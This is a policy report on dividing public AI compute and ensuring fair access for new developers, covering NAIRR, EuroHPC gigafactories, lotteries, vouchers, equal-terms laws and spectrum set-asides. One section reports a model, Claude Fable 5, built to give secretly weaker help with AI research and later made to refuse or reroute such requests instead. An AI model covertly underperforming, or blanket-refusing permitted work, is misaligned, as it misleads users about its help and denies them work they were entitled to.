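Most of these designs would create clubs. The blueprint promises its members guaranteed, cheap access and expresses only a hope that others will benefit. But it argues that a group would find it harder than a single country to withhold a model, because members with different interests would have to agree. That would help only countries that at least one member wanted to supply.

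Brookings would give members access in return for contributions and require a supermajority vote on major allocations, so that no single member could dominate or block them. Leicht would let other countries buy guaranteed access one level below that of full members, without full voting rights. A country with little money or computing power would get very little under either rule. Belfield discusses the moral case for sharing with poorer countries and notes that international agreements often work as deals. He leaves what those countries could offer as a question for further research.

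Releasing the model openly would let everyone use it, but it would weaken each country's reason to help pay for it. If a model costs $100 billion and ten countries would each gain $15 billion from it, building it is worthwhile for the group. Yet each country could save its $10 billion share by letting the other nine build the model and then downloading it. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, seem aware of this problem, since they advise middle powers to start with projects where self-interest outweighs the burdens of cooperating. An open release also couldn't be undone if the model turned out to be dangerous.

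Intelsat found a workable compromise by selling satellite capacity to non-members as well as members and charging every user the same for the same service. A poor country on a route with little traffic therefore did not have to pay more. Non-members had no vote, but they could rely on published terms.

| Test | Oxford blueprint (proposal) | Belfield's partnership (proposal) | CERN (precedent) | Intelsat after 1973 (precedent) |
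|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful mandate | Pass for members, if they sign a treaty | Pass for members, if legislatures approve it | Pass | Pass |
| No stake in who wins | Fail: it would compete with other developers | Fail: the US government and American companies would benefit most | Mostly pass: it sells no rival product, though members compete for contracts | Partial: its owners were also its customers |
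| Real control over something scarce | Fail until it has a strong model and secure chips | Pass, if it gets the best chips first | Pass for its accelerators | Pass until rival satellites and cables spread |
| Published criteria | Not specified | Not specified | Pass: scientific committees review proposed experiments | Pass: equal charges for equal service |
| Appeal and removal | Not specified | Weak: allies can complain or leave | Partial: the council appoints the director, but scientists have little outside appeal | Pass for members, through arbitration |
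| Acceptance by those who lose out | Untested | Doubtful after June 2026 | Broad, though it ended cooperation with Russia in 2024 | Broad: it had over 100 members by the mid-1980s |

The two precedents do better partly because they had easier jobs. Neither had to decide who could use a technology that might help a criminal attack a power grid, and neither had to rebuild its main equipment every year or two to stay useful.

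The gaps in the blueprint would be easier to fix than the weaknesses in Belfield's design, because his design depends on the United States making the final decisions. The founders of the European Future AI Lab could borrow from Intelsat by starting with a temporary agreement, capping the largest member's votes and promising non-members access on published terms. They would have the most freedom to do this before the laboratory has a model valuable enough to cause disputes.

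## Rules for dividing computing power and its benefits

Any steward that controls chips, such as a coalition with its own data centres, has to decide who may use them. Research programmes in the United States and Europe already do this on a small scale, mostly by having experts review applications. These programmes have helped many scientists, but they control far too little compute to change who can build a frontier model. Even the steward of a reserve many times larger would have to choose between supporting thousands of research projects and supporting one serious new developer.

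### Why governments can ration compute

Frontier AI needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these to control. Large amounts are detectable because thousands of chips in one place need a big building and a lot of electricity. By one estimate they cite, the world had only about 140 data centres of over 100 megawatts in 2023.

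Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another at the same time. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few companies supply it, so a government that wants to control the flow of chips needs the cooperation of only a few firms, such as TSMC and ASML.

An algorithm is much harder to ration than computing power, because anyone who has read the paper can use it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Talent is hard to count, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can tell researchers what to work on.

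Haydn Belfield, who proposed the international agency with control over chips, co-wrote the paper, and his design relies on all four properties. A steward dividing up its own data centre needs only to measure what each user consumes and be able to stop them.

### How the meter leaks

A steward mostly cares about what a model can do, and chip-hours become a less reliable measure of that as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, an allowance of 10^26 operations would achieve as much in two years as 8 × 10^26 does today.

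This loosens a limit on a large developer every year, but it also makes a fixed grant to a newcomer more useful. The leading companies probably get more out of each chip-hour than a newcomer would, though, because they keep their best methods secret.

A rule that counted chips by owner would treat OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, as small, because they rent nearly all of their compute. Counting by user is better. Cloud companies know who pays them, but they may not know who is behind a customer, and a developer could spread its work across several providers and subsidiaries. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers and developers to report large training runs, which would let a regulator add up the compute a developer uses across providers and subsidiaries.

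Smuggled chips don't appear in official records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about a third of China's compute. A steward that gave more to countries with little registered compute would reward smuggling, because hidden chips would make a country appear to have less compute than it does.

Measurement is still useful despite these leaks. A steward whose estimate of a country's total computing power is off by a third can still tell a university from a hyperscaler, but would struggle to enforce a precise ceiling on a company that wanted to evade it.

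### Expert review and lotteries

A steward that had 50,000 chips and kept them busy 90% of the time could hand out about 394 million chip-hours a year (50,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.9).

The usual way to divide such a supply is expert review. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that began as a pilot in January 2024, is a good example. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, sets out how it works:

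1. A team sends a proposal of under three pages, including a calculation of the compute it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess how well the project fits the programme's priorities, whether it is ready and feasible, how much it needs the resources, whether the team has the right experience, and whether the amount is justified.
3. A committee matches the chosen projects to particular machines and may change the amount.
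4. Teams hear within three months and have to use their allocation within a year. They must make the results openly available.

The review process favours applicants who have done similar work before. Dahan lists failing to show experience at a similar scale as a common mistake in proposals. That is a sensible objection to a careless applicant, but it is hard to answer for a newcomer who has never had access to the chips. NAIRR now partly addresses this by letting teams apply for start-up projects of up to three months. A team gets an answer within two weeks and can use the project's results to support a larger request.

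Applicants can exaggerate their needs to get more computing time. If a committee usually grants half of what people ask for, a team that needs 10,000 hours will request 20,000, and an honest team with the same needs will get only 5,000. NAIRR requires calculations and test runs, which makes exaggerating harder.

A more serious weakness is that every organisation supplying resources has a representative on NAIRR's matching committee, and some of the suppliers are AI companies. Applicants can hide their proposals from the private partners only if they request government-funded resources alone. A researcher planning to compete with a cloud company, or to criticise its products, might reasonably hesitate to ask for its chips.

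A lottery avoids most of these judgements. The steward checks that applicants meet a minimum standard, then draws the winners at random, as the British Academy has done with its small research grants since 2022. Unknown teams gain the most, because reputation doesn't matter once they have qualified. The draw is also quick, and lobbying can't influence it.

The obvious way to game a compute lottery is to enter many times. If each entry has a 10% chance of winning, a company that enters through ten subsidiaries has a 65% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.9^10). In 2023, more than half of the eligible entries in the US lottery for skilled-worker visas were for people entered more than once. The following year, the government gave each person a single chance, and eligible entries fell by nearly 40%. A compute lottery would need the same rule for companies, so its organizers would have to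 find out who owns each company that enters.

Lotteries suit small projects, where a few weak winners do little harm, but they are a bad way to choose one developer to receive the entire reserve for a year.

### Equal shares and need

Dividing computing power equally requires a list of people or countries, but no judgement about merit. Sharing 394 million chip-hours among about 8.3 billion people would give each person just under three minutes on one chip each year, which hardly anyone could use directly. Most of the chips would sit idle unless people could sell their minutes, in which case companies would buy most of them and the scheme would become a small cash payment.

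Dividing equally by country would give each of the UN's 193 members about 2 million chip-hours, or roughly 260 chips running all year. That is enough for a national research programme, but the shares per person would be very unequal. Tuvalu would have about 200 chip-hours for each resident and India about five chip-seconds.

Small countries would also have a strong reason to rent out their shares. Around 1990 Tonga, which has about 100,000 people, claimed 16 orbital positions for satellites. It kept several after others objected, and leased them to foreign companies. A country that rented out its chips might likewise be much better off, but the chips would go to whoever could pay, which is how the market already divides them.

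*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists as an open question whether to give states equal shares, divide shares by population, or give more to the least developed countries. Giving more to those with less has the best claim to fairness, but the steward then has to decide what counts as need. It could consider an applicant's income, the compute it already has, or the problem it wants to solve.

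Sastry and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the world's existing computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices, because new data centres there would take years to build. They admit it would be hard to check whether the right people were benefiting. A rich company could apply through a local subsidiary, and a university could apply without mentioning the cloud capacity it already rents.

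Those with the greatest need may also be least able to use the chips. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, as Dennis and colleagues point out, and a laboratory without trained engineers may leave its allocation unused. A steward might then give the unused hours to applicants who are ready to use them, most of whom would be in richer countries. Paying for training and internet connections first would cost more, but it would keep the allocation based on need.

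### Prices and safety conditions

A steward could instead let people buy compute and subsidise those who can't afford the full price. Buyers show how much they value an hour of compute by paying for it, so the steward needs fewer reviewers. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer cash to help in kind, since recipients can then buy whatever they need most.

When chips are scarce, however, much of a subsidy can go to the companies that own them. Suppose cloud companies have 100 million chip-hours to sell and their business customers spend $200 million, so the price is $2 an hour. The government then gives universities $50 million in vouchers. If supply is fixed and businesses keep to their budgets, the price rises to $2.50. The universities get 20 million hours, which businesses would otherwise have used, and the cloud companies collect an extra $50 million for the same chips.

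Davies and Vipra (2025) warn in *Computing Commons* that vouchers may simply subsidise incumbents, and note that they can't reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. In the example, the vouchers move a fifth of the compute to universities but do nothing to weaken the companies at the top.

Developers could also charge less for their models in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a standard paid ChatGPT subscription, which cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, took at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But customers in rich countries could get the lower price by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else. Requiring a local bank card would stop some of them, but it would also exclude poorer users who don't have one.

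The last rule gives more compute to developers who meet safety conditions. Everyone might receive a basic amount, with more for those who accept audits, protect their models from theft and report their test results. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud providers could classify customers' jobs to check that nobody is using shared compute to train a high-risk model. If someone breaks the rules, the provider can withdraw access at once, which would be impossible with chips it had given away.

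Developers with large safety and legal teams would find the conditions easiest to meet. Others could try to stay just below the compute threshold for them. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 and register the rest as a new project. The steward would therefore have to count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used for any earlier version it was built on.

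The main problem is that conditions attached to public compute affect only those who need it. Google can ignore them because it has its own chips. A newcomer would face stricter rules than the company it was trying to catch up with. To avoid this, a government would have to apply the same safety rules to everyone by law, and use the extra compute to help small developers pay for compliance.

### Public compute in practice

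Davies and Vipra found that most existing public compute programmes were designed for research communities, and relatively few for wider public purposes. Their review covers general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers for commercial clouds. NAIRR is mainly for universities and non-profits, though Dahan notes that companies may also be eligible.

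NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025 (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making the programme permanent (GovExec, 2026).

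The NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, that money is for operations and coordination and can't be used to buy infrastructure, so the chips have to come from elsewhere. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts NAIRR's total computing power at roughly 5,000 H100s. Dahan's list of government-supported machines in January 2026 includes 1,360 H100-class chips and many older ones.

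Companies donate much of the rest. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals only about 114 chips running for a year. Donors can also stop giving. Dahan's slides show the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". A programme that depends on gifts from the leading companies is unlikely to help anyone overtake them.

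Europe is spending much more. EuroHPC has a €7 billion budget and gives researchers free time on its supercomputers. According to Nagar and Eaves, companies can take part if they agree to publish their results, a condition that would put off a developer that wanted to sell a closed model. EuroHPC also planned to have 15 "AI factories" by 2026, which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and local industry. The most powerful has 25,000 high-performance processors, according to Agence Europe.

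The planned gigafactories are much larger. The tender allows up to seven: four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that eighteen EU countries have signed the purchasing agreement. The deadline has since moved from 12 November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. No consortium has won a contract yet.

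The headline investment is €30 billion, of which the EU and its members would provide €10 billion, according to DW. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

Private consortia will build the gigafactories, and governments will promise in advance to buy computing time rather than own the sites. The EU can commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so the public will pay for up to 34% if countries match that exactly. The consortia have to find other customers for the remaining capacity, and the tender allows hyperscalers to be among the biggest. Open Future points out that the project might depend on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. European governments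 could still use their share of the time to help newcomers, provided the contracts guarantee them that time when chips are scarce.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, is still at the design stage, so it has no allocations to judge. The governor signed SB 53, the law behind it, in September 2025. Nagar and Eaves criticised the bill for giving no specifics and only setting up a group to study the idea. The law requires a report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides money.

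China uses prices to divide compute more than the others do. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network meant to sell compute to researchers and companies as a utility, like electricity. Chinese cities have also opened more than 30 computing centres of their own. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy.

### Many projects or one frontier model

The 50,000-chip reserve would be far larger than NAIRR and twice the size of Europe's biggest AI factory.

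| Source of public compute | AI chips | Size relative to the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's government-supported H100-class chips (Dahan) | 1,360 | 3% |
| NAIRR as a whole in 2025 (Nagar and Eaves) | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | 10% |
| Europe's most powerful AI factory (Agence Europe) | 25,000 | 50% |
| Public share of one large gigafactory, if it is 34% (planned) | 34,000 | 68% |

The reserve would cost about $4.7 billion at roughly $94,000 per H100-equivalent, the cost Epoch AI projects for Huawei's Horinger campus. The reserve's 394 million chip-hours a year would be enough for 39,400 projects of 10,000 chip-hours each, or eight chips running for 52 days. That is plenty for adapting an open-weight model or studying how one works, but it is only about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

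The alternative is to train one large model. Suppose the run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, about Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. An H100 in a well-run cluster does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. The run therefore takes 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or 347 million chip-hours. That is 88% of the year's supply, so the run would occupy the entire reserve for more than ten months.

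In practice, the reserve can widen research or back one frontier entrant, but not both. The 47 million hours left after the entrant's final training run would be enough for 4,700 small projects, many more than NAIRR has supported so far. But a developer also needs compute for the experiments that come before the final run. If those experiments used as much compute as the run itself, the developer would need 694 million chip-hours, nearly twice what the reserve can supply in a year. It would also need chips to serve customers and to do a bigger run the following year.

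Backing an entrant may be too ambitious even then. Grok 4 is old by the standards of December 2026. If training runs grew at the same rate as the world's compute, 2.6-fold a year, the next run would need about 900 million chip-hours, more than two years of the reserve's output. Splitting the chips equally would be worse, because the first run would take 21 months and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

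None of the six rules can settle how to split compute between research projects and new competitors. Reviewers can compare two biology projects, but there is no scientific answer to whether thousands of them matter more than one new competitor. A legislature should decide the split before applications open, because otherwise the largest applicants will lobby for one that favors them.

A much larger reserve would avoid the choice but cost more. Sastry and colleagues describe one in which governments buy most or all of the best AI chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out. Governments might review the evidence every six months and fill only half of each order if AI were advancing too fast for society to adapt. They could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers they had not vetted.

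The paper presents this as an option to study and lists its disadvantages. The governments would need an enormous amount of money at the start, chips held back would lose value, and prices would probably rise for everyone. Above all, the reserve's managers would control the pace of an entire industry. Apart from a world AI project, the reserve would be the most powerful steward in this field and the most harmful one if captured.

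### Sharing chips, models or money

Dennis and colleagues divide international benefit sharing into three kinds: sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished models, and sharing the money made from AI. Sharing access or money could improve many people's lives without changing who builds frontier models. Sharing development resources could change the hierarchy, but only if the amounts were very large.

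The resources include compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods. Each is of limited use without the others. A country that received 10,000 chips but had no experienced engineers would struggle to train a good model, and its best graduates might leave for a laboratory abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

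Help can take the form of chips, cloud credits or knowledge of training methods. A country that owns its chips can keep working after a dispute with the supplier, while cloud credits last only as long as the supplier is willing. Donors will usually prefer credits because they are cheaper to provide and easier to withdraw from someone dangerous. Sharing knowledge of training methods could raise a follower's position at almost no expense, since the leaders would still have it. Leaders guard this knowledge closely because it could help others catch up so easily, and a leak could also help criminals and hostile governments.

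Sharing resources might even leave recipients worse off if it slowed the leaders. Dennis and colleagues give the example of scientific advances that would have spread widely anyway but arrive later because chips have gone elsewhere. This is a fair objection to moving a large share of the world's compute, but a weak one to a fund as small as the one the UN has proposed.

Access to models reaches people sooner than computing power does. A clinic can use a medical model without training one, and prices for a given level of ability have been falling. Dennis and colleagues accept that markets may spread many of the benefits on their own. But a country that relies on access improves its position only as a user of AI, and the supplier can reverse that gain overnight, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

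There are two exceptions. The first is a downloaded open-weight model, which a country can keep, although it still needs chips and staff to run it. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between an open licence and real access, and recommend a strategy to provide compute for adapting and running such models. The second is a model that is good at AI research, because access to it might help followers more than extra chips would. The leaders know this too, and could remove the part of the benefit that matters for the hierarchy by limiting who gets access or banning use of the model to develop rivals.

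Money is the most flexible benefit. If a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue gave away a tenth of it, the $6.5 billion would buy about 69,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's projected cost, or give about $9 to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A poor country might sensibly spend its share on clean water instead.

Companies have little reason to make such gifts, so some proposals ask them to commit before the profits arrive. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, a developer would promise to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion, and by then its rivals might be unable to catch up. OpenAI's history is also discouraging. It originally capped investors' returns and promised the excess to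 its non-profit parent, but in 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the parent a stake of about 26%.

Governments could tax AI companies and spend the money abroad, although only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Such a fund would protect poorer countries against some of the inequality that AI might cause, since its income would grow with the companies' profits. It would also give those countries a financial interest in the leading companies staying ahead.

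## Reserved places and fair terms for new developers

New developers who run out of time on a public computer have to buy chips, cloud services and often model access from the companies they hope to compete with. Governments can protect them by requiring those suppliers to serve competitors on equal terms, or by reserving some capacity that established firms may not take. They have done both with telephones and radio spectrum, with mixed results. In AI, equal-terms rules have only been proposed so far, and reserving capacity for commercial competitors is largely untried.

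### Suppliers that compete with their customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell model access to companies that build applications, and they also sell their own applications. In *AI Neutrality*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue that this gives a model developer a reason to hold back its own customers. Developers also invest in some of those customers. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund owns part of the legal company Harvey, so OpenAI would gain if other legal start-ups got slower service. Ramzanali and Rajan do not claim that OpenAI has slowed any customer's service.

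The main case is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on Anthropic's Claude by default. In April 2025 Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

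Some of Windsurf's users left. OpenAI's purchase of the company fell through, partly because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google then paid $2.4 billion for key Windsurf staff and technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest.

Customers can switch models, which limits this power. OpenAI had half of business spending on model access at the end of 2023 but 27% in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that this turnover may amount to a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a few months to exploit its customers before the next one takes over. Windsurf's case partly supports them, since five days is too short to rebuild a product around another model.

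### What an equal-terms law would require

The draft law would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions. It would also ban giving any person or group an unreasonable advantage. Businesses that an AI developer owns or has invested in would count as customers. A developer could still charge more for faster service if anyone could buy it. It could not charge customers for switching models, favour its affiliates when computing power is short, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service.

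The exceptions cover companies controlled by foreign adversaries, organisations on sanctions or security lists, and compliance with court orders. Another exception, for fraud and security incidents, is faultily worded. It states that the law does not require a developer to protect against malicious activity, but it was presumably meant to allow a developer to do so.

Most of the arguments would be over the term "similarly situated", which the draft does not define. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but Anthropic could reply that a customer about to join its biggest competitor is not in the same situation as other coding companies.

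Equal prices may not be enough either. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* in Interconnects, the newsletter of open-model researcher Nathan Lambert. Suppose a programmer uses 20 million input and 4 million output tokens a month. An independent coding company would pay Anthropic $400 to serve them. If Anthropic sold its own coding tool for $200 a month, the independent company would have to charge at least twice as much or lose money.

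Anthropic could obey an equal-price rule by charging its own coding division $400 on paper. The division would lose $200, but the $400 would stay inside Anthropic. Telephone regulators dealt with this by requiring a company's retail price to cover its wholesale price plus the cost of retailing. The draft law has no such test. Existing antitrust law offers little help, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), where the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal with its competitors.

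The draft also leaves unclear whether its rules cover a developer's own researchers. If they don't, a developer could avoid the duty by never selling its best model. The law would then encourage secrecy, which could help a leading developer stay ahead.

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass the law. They expect a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to end up in court and doubt that companies would restrain themselves. The history of net neutrality, the equal-treatment rule for internet providers, supports their view. US regulators adopted it in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025.

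They don't settle on an enforcer, but suggest the FTC, the communications regulator or a new agency, possibly alongside lawsuits by states and private parties. A start-up given five days' notice that it will lose service cannot wait for any of these to finish a case. The most useful addition would be a rule that service continues until the dispute is decided, unless there is an urgent security risk.

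### The dispute over training rival models

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also set the model to give weaker help, without the user knowing, with developing frontier language models. This included help with the software that trains a model across thousands of chips. The original notice, quoted by Interconnects, said Anthropic might alter the user's request or adjust the model itself.

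Researchers found the notice in a 319-page document within hours, and Anthropic changed the policy the next day. It now sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. By default, such requests made through the API get a refusal and a reason. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

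The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* distinguishes the secrecy from the decision to withhold the model's abilities from AI researchers. The reversal addressed only the secrecy. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the refusals altogether.

Anthropic says the restriction is needed because it could otherwise speed up developers whose systems are as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. This would justify refusing a careless developer, but the restriction depends on what the user is trying to build, so a competitor with excellent safeguards is refused just as one with none would be. Anthropic also still uses its strongest models to speed up its own research.

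Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the view that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert called it a market entrenchment tactic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests a narrower motive, that Anthropic was mainly worried about competitors in China.

Anthropic estimated that the original restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on competition, because few people develop frontier models. A restriction could affect most of a competitor's research without affecting ordinary users.

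Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, which Fortune (2026) quotes. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a company in second place could use the best model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and another company could overtake it. The rule would therefore narrow the gap between companies without necessarily slowing anyone down. Enforcing it would require inspectors who could see how a company uses its models internally.

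The Vanderbilt draft would not clearly forbid Anthropic's restriction, because a ban that covers every outside customer treats them all alike. Ramzanali and Rajan say that equal treatment should extend to a provider's own uses, which would make the ban hard to defend. Their draft's rule against unreasonable advantages might cover advantages Anthropic gives its own researchers, but the rule does not mention a developer's internal research.

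A better rule would let competitors use the model for AI research if they met a published safety standard, and someone other than Anthropic would decide whether they met it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski says he thinks Anthropic's basic mistake was to assume that the decision was "theirs to make".

### Equal terms for chips and cloud services

Anthropic rents cloud computing from Amazon and Google, so a duty on cloud companies could protect it too. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so it could supply a model developer it had partnered with.

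Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, suggests treating cloud companies somewhat like telephone networks, which had to carry everyone's calls. The cloud companies would also have to disclose how much compute they control, who gets it (including themselves) and on what terms. A start-up that was refused compute could use those figures to check whether the supplier had really run out of chips.

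Equal terms alone would not get a new developer chips if a cloud company had already sold all its capacity for the next two years. The developer would still have to wait in the queue with other buyers. To get chips sooner, it would need capacity that established buyers could not reserve first.

### Caps, quotas and set-asides

Several people have proposed limits on compute, mostly for reasons other than competition. In a 2023 article for *Time*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a model, to be lowered over time. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed a training limit of 10^27 operations, about twice what Grok 4 used. A ceiling like this would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead with bigger training runs, but it would not give new developers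 any chips.

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing time to use, sell or give away. This would be more like an income for individuals than a way for new developers to enter the market.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 included a compute quota. It would have limited most countries to 790 million units of "total processing performance" over three years. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so each country could have imported roughly 50,000 of them, with exceptions for approved companies and small orders. About 18 close allies had no limit. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule shows that a government can write a compute quota in countable units, but this quota would have held back those trying to catch up.

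Detailed plans to cap one company's share of AI compute to protect competition are much harder to find. One model is the cap on radio spectrum used by the US communications regulator, the FCC. From 1994, it let no mobile company hold more than 45 of about 180 megahertz in most areas. The FCC removed the cap in 2003, and by the end of 2005 mergers had cut the six national carriers to four.

A cap of 10% each would reduce the five hyperscalers' combined share of AI compute from 71% to 50% at most. Because total compute is growing so fast, the cap need not involve confiscating chips. Suppose a company has 14 units out of a world total of 100, and the total grows to 260 in a year. The cap would then be 26 units, so the company could still expand by 86%. But other buyers would have to take the chips it would otherwise have bought, or total compute would grow more slowly.

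A set-aside would instead reserve part of each new data centre. Goodman suggests "civic compute credits" for non-profits, local governments and schools, modelled on the channels that US cable companies had to provide for public use. She does not include commercial competitors, but a legislature could add them. Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents for Google in the third quarter of 2026. A 5% set-aside would reserve 100,000 of them, twice the 50,000-chip public reserve in the earlier example.

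Cable companies accepted such terms partly because they needed permission to run wires along public streets. Data centres need building permits and often want tax breaks, which gives governments similar leverage. American courts require conditions on a building permit to be related and roughly proportionate to the project's effects, so a requirement to reserve a large amount of free computing time might not survive a challenge. A government would face less legal risk if it paid for the reserved time or attached the condition to a tax break.

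### What became of protected entrants elsewhere

Governments have reserved spectrum, airport slots and seabed for newcomers or weaker competitors. The terms differed a good deal.

| Scheme | Who qualified | What they got | Limit on selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian spectrum auction, 2008 | Companies with under 10% of national mobile revenue | 40 of 90 megahertz in the main band | No sale to established carriers for five years |
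| US "C block" spectrum auction, 1996 | Companies with revenue under $125 million and assets under $500 million | Licences only they could bid for, with discounts and ten years to pay for small firms | Restricted for five years |
| US spectrum auction, 2014–15 | Companies with average revenue under $40 million | 15% off, or 25% if revenue was under $15 million | Repay part or all of the discount if sold within five years |
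| EU airport slots, since 1993 | Mainly airlines with fewer than five slots at the airport that day | First claim on half of the unallocated slots | Restricted for two summer or two winter seasons |
| International seabed | Developing countries and companies they sponsor | Half of each area that a richer applicant surveys | The seabed authority must agree |

Among newcomers in Canada, four companies spent the most. Quebecor, a cable and media group, paid C$555 million and built a lasting mobile business. Wind Mobile paid C$442 million for its licences but was sold for about C$300 million in 2014. Mobilicity paid C$243 million and sought protection from its creditors in 2013. Shaw, another cable company, paid C$190 million and then decided not to build a network with the spectrum. Rogers, the largest established carrier, acquired Mobilicity and Shaw's unused licences in 2015, after the five-year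 restriction ended.

Shaw later bought Wind, and Quebecor took it over in 2023. Of the four, only Quebecor was still an independent competitor after 15 years, and it had started with cable customers, shops and a brand. Canadians did benefit from the reserved spectrum. In 2019 Canada's Competition Bureau found that the three national carriers charged 35–40% less in places where a smaller competitor had more than 5.5% of the market, though other differences between regions could explain part of the gap.

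In the 1996 US spectrum auction, easy credit encouraged newcomers to bid more than their businesses could support. Bids totalled $10.2 billion. NextWave, the largest bidder, bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences, could not pay and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC took the licences back and resold them for nearly $16 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the FCC had no right to cancel them. Much of the spectrum lay unused for years before large carriers bought it.

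In the auction that ended in January 2015, two small companies won $13.3 billion of licences and claimed $3.3 billion in discounts. The satellite television company Dish, which had revenue of over $14 billion, owned 85% of each. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish controlled both companies in practice, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The FCC also began to cap the discount for each small bidder, usually at $25 million, which made it much less profitable for a large company to use a small one as a front.

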